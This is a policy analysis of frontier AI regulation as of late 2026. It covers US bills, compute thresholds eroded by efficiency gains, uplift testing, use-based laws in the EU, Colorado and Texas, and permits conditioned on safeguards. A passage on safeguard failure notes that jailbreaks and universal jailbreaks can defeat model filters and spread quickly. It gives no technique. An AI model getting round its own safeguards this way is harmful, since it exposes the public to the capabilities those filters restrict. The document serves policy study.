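*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a testing regime, give the government power to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. The bills differ on who does the testing and how much a developer must do before release.

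| Bill and main sponsors | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
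| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

The SAFE AI draft goes furthest in regulating how models are developed. It would require tests before internal as well as external deployment, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, described the aim more modestly in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), saying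 that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the first version on July 23, 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. They took it from a longer discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered developers who trained models using more than roughly 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws on AI model development. The revised FRONTIER Act has no such provision, and Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of it.

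According to Hashim and colleagues, the Trump administration already requires approval before release in effect, and the MONITOR bill would formalize that approach. If the bill passed, a later president couldn't simply drop the requirement, because it would be set by statute. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The United States is thus close to having a permit system for the most advanced models, although Congress is still deciding whether to enact one.

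The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement for testing before release is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with each new model. In the 1980s, an air agency could spend two years reviewing a plant without the plant's technology changing much. An AI developer might replace its best model several times in two years, so a slow agency would either delay every release or approve models without adequate review.

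### Why the same number of operations buys more each year

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, raised the main objection to compute thresholds early, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker questioned whether training compute was a good guide to risk and warned that fixed thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the thresholds' purpose, which is only to select models for a closer look. Some mistakes are acceptable in such a filter, and they expected improving efficiency to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually.

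However, it is worse for the filter to miss a dangerous model than to select a harmless one. If it selects a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and the tests correct the error, but nobody is obliged to test a dangerous model that the filter misses.

By the end of 2026 this had become a practical problem. On December 4, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of the computation used to train them had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, citing a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. One reply noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above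 10^26.

Some of the most capable models in the world therefore fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations that defines a frontier model in three American states. Anthropic may still be a covered developer because of its larger models, but the duties for each new frontier model wouldn't apply to those below the threshold. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 may still cover many of them.

The arithmetic suggests that the gap will keep growing. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. If an ability first takes 10^26 operations, the amount it takes after *t* years is

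operations needed = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

After two years the divisor is 36 and the result is about 2.8 × 10^24. The compute needed for the ability also falls below the EU's threshold, after roughly 15 months. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing, by about fourfold a year since 2010 according to Heim and Koessler. The last column below continues that trend from a starting point of 10^26.

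| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Largest training run, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

Within a year, a training-compute threshold fixed at 10^26 operations is too high to catch systems with the ability it was meant to cover and too low to single out the leading systems. Air pollution law has never had this problem, because a ton of nitrogen oxides is the same quantity now as in 1977. Setting a threshold by training compute is like defining a major source of pollution by how much fuel it burns, if each gallon produced six times as much pollution as it did the year before.

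Both columns could be wrong. The first assumes that efficiency gains are the same for small and large runs, but many improvements help large runs more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves only about a tenth of the computation in a run of 10^20 operations but three quarters in a run of 10^25. A developer with a small budget may therefore need more computation than the table shows. The last column could be too high, given how little computation Kaplan reported for most of the Claude models. Even with these corrections, the level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to would change over time, and Kaplan's figures show that some frontier models already fall below the threshold.

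What a model can do also depends on how much computation it uses to answer, which its training total does not include. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, that it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first worked through a million tokens of reasoning, it would use about 2 × 10^17, a thousand times as many, and might solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong.

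This way of working has spread since lawmakers chose their thresholds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a combined capability index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the change around April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that either caused it, though Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o with o3 also suggests a link.

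Other critics worry that the thresholds will cover too many developers. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Kaplan's correction suggests that forecasts based on public estimates may be too high, but even half that number would be far more models than five labs would produce. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for setting the threshold at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

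Lowering the threshold would address the gap that Kaplan's figures point to by covering more of the efficient models that now fall below it, but it would also cover more of the startups that Sacks wants to spare. A count of operations alone can't distinguish small companies with dangerous models from those with harmless ones.

### Changing the number

Supporters of compute thresholds usually reply that governments can update them. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure as technology changes, and SB 53 directs California's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027. Updating by statute is slower. Under the SAFE AI draft, most measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the computation needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, it would fall almost fifteenfold in that time.

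Whether to raise or lower the threshold isn't obvious either. Heim and Koessler give efficiency gains as a reason to lower it, but experience might show that models just above it pose little danger, which would be a reason to raise it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more small developers, who find the duties harder to meet. The danger from any given ability also depends partly on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

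One alternative is to adjust each model's total for progress since a base year. Heim and Koessler consider this measure, called effective compute, a better guide to risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. At a sixfold yearly gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations two years after the base year would have an effective total of about 1.1 × 10^26 and would cross the American threshold. But estimates of the yearly gain range from threefold to sixtyfold, which would put the same model's effective total anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to about 10^28. A developer and a regulator could therefore use different credible estimates to reach opposite conclusions about whether the model crosses the threshold.

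Pretraining loss, the measure that Pachocki proposed for common limits, avoids that dispute because it needs no estimate of efficiency. Under his proposal, developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. He acknowledged that loss is hard to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits as one measure among several but prefer other ways of slowing development. Loss would be a poor trigger by itself because a regulator using it alone would have put Lorica's two models, GPT-4o and o3, in the same class.

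### Testing capability directly

The more thorough reply to the objection is to use test results rather than compute to decide who faces the serious duties. Some developers already do a version of this in their safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with only basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

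The next step is to turn that description into a test. The Frontier Model Forum describes one in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. Testers compare the two groups' success rates, and the difference is often called uplift. Uplift is more relevant to a regulator than a model's exam score because it measures what the model adds to what people could do without it.

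Suppose a law sets the threshold at an uplift of 10 percentage points, and testers recruit 80 novices. Two of the 40 without the model succeed (5 percent), compared with eight of the 40 who have it (20 percent). The measured uplift is 15 points, which is above the threshold. But with groups this small, the 95 percent margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the true uplift could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to roughly 11 to 19 points, and the regulator could be fairly confident that the model had crossed the threshold. Recruiting 800 novices for every dangerous skill and every new model would be slow and expensive.

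A capability threshold therefore needs a rule for inconclusive results as well as a number. A cautious legislature could apply the strict duties unless the developer shows that uplift is below 10 points. The developer would then bear the burden of the smaller trial's uncertainty, much as Judge Arraj left the owner with the risk of misjudging a plant's emissions in the Louisiana-Pacific case. A legislature more worried about holding back useful models could require the regulator to prove that uplift exceeds 10 points, in which case the same trial would leave the model in the lighter class.

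Someone also has to choose which capabilities to test and what counts as passing. In the voluntary frameworks, the developer chooses both. ARI and its co-signatories want Congress to replace this arrangement with binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The SAFE AI draft goes in that direction, while the revised FRONTIER Act would provide for outside testing without binding federal safety standards.

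Tests also have to keep up with the models. Writing for the testing organization METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities a model needs to speed up AI research are getting harder to measure. This makes it more difficult to apply a rule like the one in the SAFE AI draft, which would let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities. If the tests are too easy, two very different models can both get nearly full marks, and the regulator won't know how much more capable the newer one is.

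Compute would still be useful at the planning stage. A developer could report its expected total training compute before starting, so the agency could prepare, and the tests could follow during development. They would have to take place before the developer's own staff began to rely on the model, since a test timed to the public release could come after months of internal use.

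## The case for regulating AI by use

Tests of a model's abilities show what it could do, but supporters of use-based rules doubt that legal duties should depend on those abilities. Suppose the model behind the invoice summaries rates women slightly lower than men whenever it compares people. This harms nobody in bookkeeping, but in a product that ranks job applicants, the same flaw keeps some women from being hired. A use-based law would cover only the hiring product.

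Many American state legislators already lean toward regulating AI by use. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a review of state AI bills, found that most state legislative activity doesn't concern how developers build their systems.

### The main arguments

Perault (2025) argues for regulating AI by use in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would profit if building models stayed cheap and lightly regulated. Perault's argument is mostly historical. American law did not regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, but it held people liable for what they did with them. Similarly, someone who injures another person with a hammer is liable for the injury, and no special law governs how manufacturers make hammers.

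This history is selective, because governments do approve new drugs and aircraft designs before anyone may sell them, and air agencies review large plants before construction. Hammers don't need advance approval because one hammer can do only limited damage. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI model is more like a hammer or an aircraft, so the hammer analogy can't settle the dispute.

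Stoica (2026), a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, objects in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that rules based on capability treat a model as guilty of what it might do. But governments do test people before letting them fly passengers or perform surgery, and a required test before a model's release is closer to that kind of licensing than to imprisonment.

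Perault's second argument is that rules on building models would leave customers with fewer developers to choose from, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complicated rules and a startup can't. The argument is stronger against a threshold based on compute alone than against California's law. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California applies its strictest duties only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Use-based rules also burden small firms, though different ones. A ten-person company that buys software to screen applicants takes on duties under both the EU and Colorado laws.

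Perault also argues that rules on development don't protect consumers directly. Fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not the offender used AI, and a law on how engineers train models doesn't change that. Governments may lack the means to enforce existing law, so Perault suggests technical training for prosecutors and better information sharing between agencies.

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, makes a similar case and includes a free-speech argument. If publishing a model is a form of speech, a law that requires permission to publish one may violate the US Constitution. A federal appeals court set some precedent for this in Junger v. Daley (2000), when it held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But nobody reads model parameters that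 way. The argument is also weak against a requirement to test a model that the developer keeps on its own servers.

The magazine's list of places to enforce rules on use includes app stores, cloud providers and payment systems. An app store can remove a product, a cloud provider can close an account, and a payment company can refuse to handle a seller's money. A government that works through these companies doesn't have to find every user.

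Supporters add that nobody can recall an open-weight model. A new duty on the developer doesn't reach the copies, but a rule on hiring still binds an employer who runs one. People who favor capability rules argue that because a model can't be recalled, a government has to check it before its release. Regulating use makes sense for harms that come through employers, banks and other organizations that a regulator can find, while checking models before release makes more sense for harms that a stranger with a copy could cause.

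### How the EU classifies a system

The EU's AI Act uses both approaches. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) describes it as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models. The much longer part on AI systems has a separate "high-risk" class, and whether a system falls into it depends mainly on its intended purpose.

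A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider, the company that puts it on the market, has in mind. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an official establishes this purpose from the instructions, advertising, sales material, public statements and technical documents. Misuse doesn't count toward the intended purpose, even if the provider could have foreseen it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

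A system can then be high-risk in two ways. One is through product safety law, if the system is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by a third party. The other is through a list in Annex III of the Act, which covers particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces
- critical infrastructure
- education
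- employment
- access to essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

A system on the list can be exempt from the class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. A provider relying on this exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database, although a 2026 amendment shortened the registration form. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically.

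The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's classification either, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being classified as high-risk.

Most of those duties fall on the provider. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its training data for likely biases, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security. For most uses on the list, the provider then assesses its own compliance without an outside inspector.

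The deployer, the organization that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep the logs for at least six months. Public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders that score borrowers, must also assess the system's effect on people's rights before using it.

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A company that used the invoice model to rank applicants would take on the provider's duties, even if it had never trained a model.

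None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for listed uses and August 2, 2027 for the product route. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, partly because technical standards and national assessment bodies weren't ready. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

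The provider decides the intended purpose before anyone uses the system, so a closer match for this trigger in air permitting is the forecast of future emissions that a plant's owner makes before rebuilding an old dryer, rather than actual emissions. In both cases the regulator starts from what a company expects to happen, which gives the company a reason to understate its plans.

### Colorado and Texas

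Colorado's trigger is closer to actual use. The state passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It applies from January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

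Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data when someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The bill exempts a tool that only summarizes applications for a person to read, with no score or recommendation that sways the outcome.

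The duties are mainly about information. Developers must tell deployers what the technology is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and where it shouldn't be used. Deployers must tell people about the technology beforehand and, after an unfavorable decision, explain within 30 days what part it played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

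Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. Perault is right that enforcing rules on use takes resources, and Colorado has so far provided very little.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class, such as people of one race or sex. A disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, isn't enough by itself to prove intent.

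Texas also leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives companies 60 days to fix a violation. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't. A company isn't liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing, which gives companies one less reason to avoid looking for problems.

### One hiring tool under three laws

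Suppose a vendor sells a tool that scores 1,000 applicants and passes the best 100 to a recruiter. Half the applicants are women, but only 40 of the 100 are, so the tool passes 8 percent of the women and 12 percent of the men. The vendor trained it on records of past hires, most of whom were men, and nobody intended the result.

| | EU | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the law would apply | The vendor intends the tool for recruitment | The score affects who gets the job | Only if someone intended to discriminate |
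| Must the vendor look for bias before selling? | Yes | No | No |
| What a rejected applicant receives | Notice that the employer uses the tool, and an explanation on request | Notice, an account of the tool's role, a chance to correct data, and possibly a human review | Nothing under this law |
| When it applies | December 2, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

The EU is the only one of the three that tries to prevent the problem. Recruitment is on its list, and the exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply because scoring applicants is a form of profiling. The vendor should find the bias when it examines the hiring records. But no outsider checks this before the sale, and a vendor that releases the tool before the December 2027 deadline can keep selling the same design to private employers.

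If hiring software in Colorado passed men at one and a half times the rate it passed women, a woman rejected for a job would learn that software had scored her, but not that the rates differed. To show the difference, she would need figures for the whole pool of applicants. She could still sue under the state's existing discrimination law, and the court would divide fault between the vendor and the employer.

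The vendor or employer could be held liable under the Texas law only with evidence of intent, such as an email asking for a tool that filters out women. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller confirms that the law covers employers who use AI in hiring but that unintentional bias doesn't violate it. A private employer in Texas doesn't have to disclose the tool, because the duty to disclose AI applies only to government agencies and health care providers. Federal employment law still applies to the unequal result.

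### Rules on uses and rules on conduct

The Texas law depends almost entirely on what a person was trying to do with the AI system. Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, thinks this focus on conduct matters more than the distinction between models and uses. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a May 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball separates three approaches. A government can approve models, write rules for each expected use of AI, or apply the same laws on conduct whatever technology someone uses. Ball prefers the third. Fraud is illegal whether or not someone uses a chatbot, and he thinks legislators need to act only where existing law is too burdensome or misses a new kind of crime.

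Ball wrote the post on the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could talk with people and interpret video from a phone's camera. During the demonstration, a researcher asked it to guess his emotions from his face, and it did. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball asked whether this made ChatGPT illegal in European offices, and why it should, since anyone may lawfully look at a colleague's face and guess the same thing.

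The example shows why Ball finds the EU's categories too broad. A legislature that regulates uses has to anticipate what people will do with a technology that changes every few months, and it may ban harmless cases along with harmful ones. Standards of conduct change slowly, so laws based on them need less revision. AEI (2025) goes further, arguing that neither states nor Congress should regulate AI as such.

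Ball's comparison leaves out scale, though. A manager who guesses that one employee looks unhappy does little harm, but an employer whose cameras score the emotions of 5,000 employees every minute can use the results to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Older law had no reason to forbid inferring employees' emotions because no employer could do it to everyone at once. A legislature could respond with a rule on workplace surveillance that doesn't mention AI, but it would still have to decide which uses of the information to forbid.

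Ball was responding to Samuel Hammond, then of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had argued that rules based on use often reach much further than rules aimed at a technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had agreed, warning that a government regulating use would have to check what everyone does with everything, whereas the developer can handle rules on models by itself. Ball replied that they had confused use with conduct. Hammond answered in a comment that the emotion example supported his original point, and that even laws on conduct cover more people than a compute threshold that singles out a few frontier labs.

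Hammond seems right about the number of people covered. Colorado's law alone could apply to thousands of employers, landlords and lenders. But their duties are fairly light and apply only when AI affects an important decision about someone. The disagreement is also smaller than it appears, since Ball accepted the federal reporting rules for models above 10^26 operations as "basically fine".

### Users who hide their purpose

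A common objection to use-based rules is that criminals won't disclose what they use AI for. Someone planning a cyberattack won't tell the developer or a regulator.

Supporters reply that criminal law has never depended on knowing offenders' plans in advance. Prosecutors investigate afterwards, and the threat of punishment deters some people. App stores, cloud providers and payment companies can also stop some offenders whom no one has identified. For example, a website that sells fake nude images by subscription needs a way to collect money, and a payment company can stop processing its payments.

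Both replies work best against a business. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer and sells nothing doesn't need an app store or a payment company. Punishment also comes after the damage, and it may not deter an attacker in a country that won't extradite. Most societies accept these limits for ordinary fraud, because victims can sometimes recover their money and no single fraud is a catastrophe. The limits are much harder to accept for an attack that could kill thousands of people. Some harms can also occur before anyone has used a model for anything.

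The Texas law has a large gap. It forbids developing or deploying a system with the aim of encouraging crime, violence or self-harm, but a company isn't liable when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. If a developer made a model that is very good at hacking and didn't mean to encourage attacks, the law wouldn't require the developer to restrict who uses it.

### Models with no single purpose

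General-purpose models are a separate problem for a law based on intended purpose. A developer can truthfully say it intends its chatbot for whatever customers want, and that purpose fits none of the law's categories.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. One line in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude those uses if the advertising promotes them. The provider can either accept the duties, potentially for hiring, lending and border control all at once, or clearly rule out those uses in everything it publishes. If it rules them out and a customer uses the system to rank applicants anyway, the customer takes on the provider's duties, perhaps without knowing enough about the training data to meet them.

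Colorado's law is more lenient toward developers. It doesn't cover a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids that use. An employer who sets up the chatbot to score job applicants loses the exemption, because the employer intends it for such decisions.

These answers deal reasonably well with a general model that ends up in a hiring department, but not with the model's ability to help a hacker, because hacking isn't a service offered to employers or banks and isn't on the EU's list. European legislators met this problem while writing the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, and the Parliament and Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models. So even the most detailed use-based law relies on capability for this part of the problem. Maldonado favors the same division, with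 frontier laws for mass casualties and other catastrophes and separate laws for discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data.

The EU has since tried a third approach for one kind of misuse. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers general image models that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to reliably prevent it. A recital adds that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images. Two companies could therefore offer equally capable models for the same ordinary purposes, and only the one without reasonable safeguards would break the law.

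## The case for letting enforceable limits lower a model's status

Under the EU's rule on intimate images, whether a provider may offer an image model at all depends on the provider's safeguards. A government could also regulate a dangerous model more or less strictly based on its safeguards, much as the air rules for a data center depend on whether its running hours are capped. The law would presume that every model above a capability threshold needs the strictest treatment, then relax that treatment if the developer accepts binding limits on who can use the model or what they can get from it. Such a model would be the AI counterpart of a synthetic minor source.

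Suppose tests show that the model behind the invoice summaries could help an amateur break into company networks. Its developer would normally have to get government approval before releasing it and pay for a yearly outside audit. To avoid both, the developer accepts a permit under which it checks every customer's identity, blocks requests for help with hacking, logs how people use the model and doesn't publish the parameters. If the developer later wants to drop the hacking filter, it must first get the approval it avoided. Under air law, a plant's owner must do the same when relaxing a limit would make the plant a major source.

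The strict duties to protect the model's parameters and control its internal use would still have to depend on capability alone, whatever limits the developer accepted. A thief who copies the parameters can run the model without the filter, and so can the developer's own staff.

### Why a limit should count

If duties depend only on capability, a developer who spends a year building good filters gets the same treatment as one who builds none. EPA's 1978 definition of potential emissions had the same flaw until the D.C. Circuit made the agency count pollution controls. If AI rules counted safeguards in the same way, good ones would save a developer time and money, and its competitors would have to match them or accept slower releases.

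The design would also spare deployments that pose little danger. A hospital might let forty doctors use a very capable model on a closed network to draft letters to patients. The same model could do far more damage if anyone with a credit card could use it. A rule based on capability alone treats the two deployments alike, while a rule based on use might cover the hospital, because medicine is a sensitive field, and miss the hacking ability available to anyone using the public version.

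### When the limit fails

This bargain makes the public's safety depend on the limit, because the model still has the dangerous ability. A plant that runs 10 percent over its cap emits roughly 10 percent more than it should, but a filter on an AI model can fail much more suddenly. Users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and one that works can spread online within hours. Criminals also have good reason to attack a filter, while nobody outside a plant is trying to switch off its scrubbers.

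Even developers with strong safeguards expect some of these attacks to succeed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant. It thought people would probably eventually find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that unlock a wide range of blocked abilities at once. A regulator who accepts a filter as an operating limit therefore has to decide how much failure to tolerate. If any bypass voids the permit, every model will eventually lose it, and developers will have little reason to seek one.

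Limits on access let fewer people through when they fail than filters on requests do. When a criminal gets past an identity check, one more person has the model, whereas anyone can copy a published jailbreak. That is a reason to give more credit for vetting customers. Neither kind of limit works for an open-weight model.

### Whether safeguards can rebut the EU presumption

The EU's AI Act appears to resemble this design, since a developer can rebut the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official online text of the Act, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics".

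The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that the phrase does not cover safeguards, though a developer might read it that way. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that the developer bears the burden of rebutting the presumption. The Commission considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that influences the model's capabilities. Freshfields, another law firm, likewise says the developer must show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the evidence can include test scores and scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting performance from the size of a model and its training. The strict duties stay in force while the Commission decides.

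A filter changes what users can get from a model but not what the model can do, so it probably wouldn't keep the model out of the strict class. A developer might do that by showing that a large training run went badly and produced a mediocre model. If the Commission rejects the developer's argument, the model belongs to the strict class from the moment it met the legal conditions, not from the date of the decision.

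Once a model is in the strict class, its developer must reduce systemic risks and needs safeguards to do it. The EU thus treats safeguards like the control technology that a major source of air pollution must install, not like the cap that keeps a plant from being major. Restricting access might help a developer if the Commission has placed its model in the strict class even though the model is below the compute threshold, because the number of business users is one of the factors the Commission considers. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and a large cut in the number of customers could be one.

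One advantage of ignoring safeguards is that nobody can change a model's class by removing them. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less than that. If the EU had put such a model in a lighter class because of its safeguards, they could disappear without anyone taking on the original developer's duties.

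### Company frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks are closer to the conditional design, because a model that reaches one of their capability thresholds needs stronger safeguards before release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes this kind of process as a loop in which a company that finds a model over the threshold adds safety measures and then assesses it again. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR compared twelve published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine.

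Two releases in April 2026 show how much depends on what a company has written into its safety framework. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" under its framework, added safeguards, started a program of access for trusted users and published the results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but no threshold applied to it, because Anthropic had dropped hacking from its framework in February. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which Anthropic published two months after the release, recalls that the company limited Mythos Preview to a small group of network defenders and makers of critical software, but this restriction was voluntary.

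California's law makes these frameworks partly binding. Anterola and colleagues note that the state can penalize a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for falling below a standard common to all developers. The developer writes the framework and can later revise it, as if a plant's owner could write and revise its own air permit.

### Estimating harm from capability and release together

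Anterola and colleagues propose a way to compare the companies' thresholds by estimating how much harm each would allow. For hacking, they begin with each kind of attack separately:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this for each kind of attack with and without the model's help, then add up the differences. The total is the extra harm if anyone can use the model through the developer's public service. They multiply this total by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for the public service and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, since users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

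In a made-up example, criminals attack small firms 1,000 times a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and do $1 million of damage each time they succeed, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. With a model's help, they make 1,500 attempts and succeed 4 percent of the time, which raises the expected harm to $60 million. The model therefore adds $40 million. If vetting customers cuts the exposure factor to 0.05, the added harm falls to $2 million.

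An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Someone with a 50 percent chance at each of four steps succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If a model raises two of those chances to 90 percent, the attacker succeeds about 20 percent of the time. In biology, some steps require materials and laboratory skill that a model's advice can't supply, so a model that helps a lot with the reading may raise the overall chance of success much less. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biology too thin to produce a figure.

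They did calculate a figure for hacking. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, they calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. They compared this with the $1 billion in damage that California's law uses to define a catastrophic risk. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, the developer's limits would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access would allow.

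That percentage corresponds to the cap on generator-hours. A model that adds more harm needs tighter limits to stay below $1 billion, just as a plant with dirtier engines has to run less to stay below its threshold. Anterola and colleagues conclude that only internal use clearly meets the target. Access for trusted customers might meet it if audits showed that the identity checks, filters and monitoring worked well enough.

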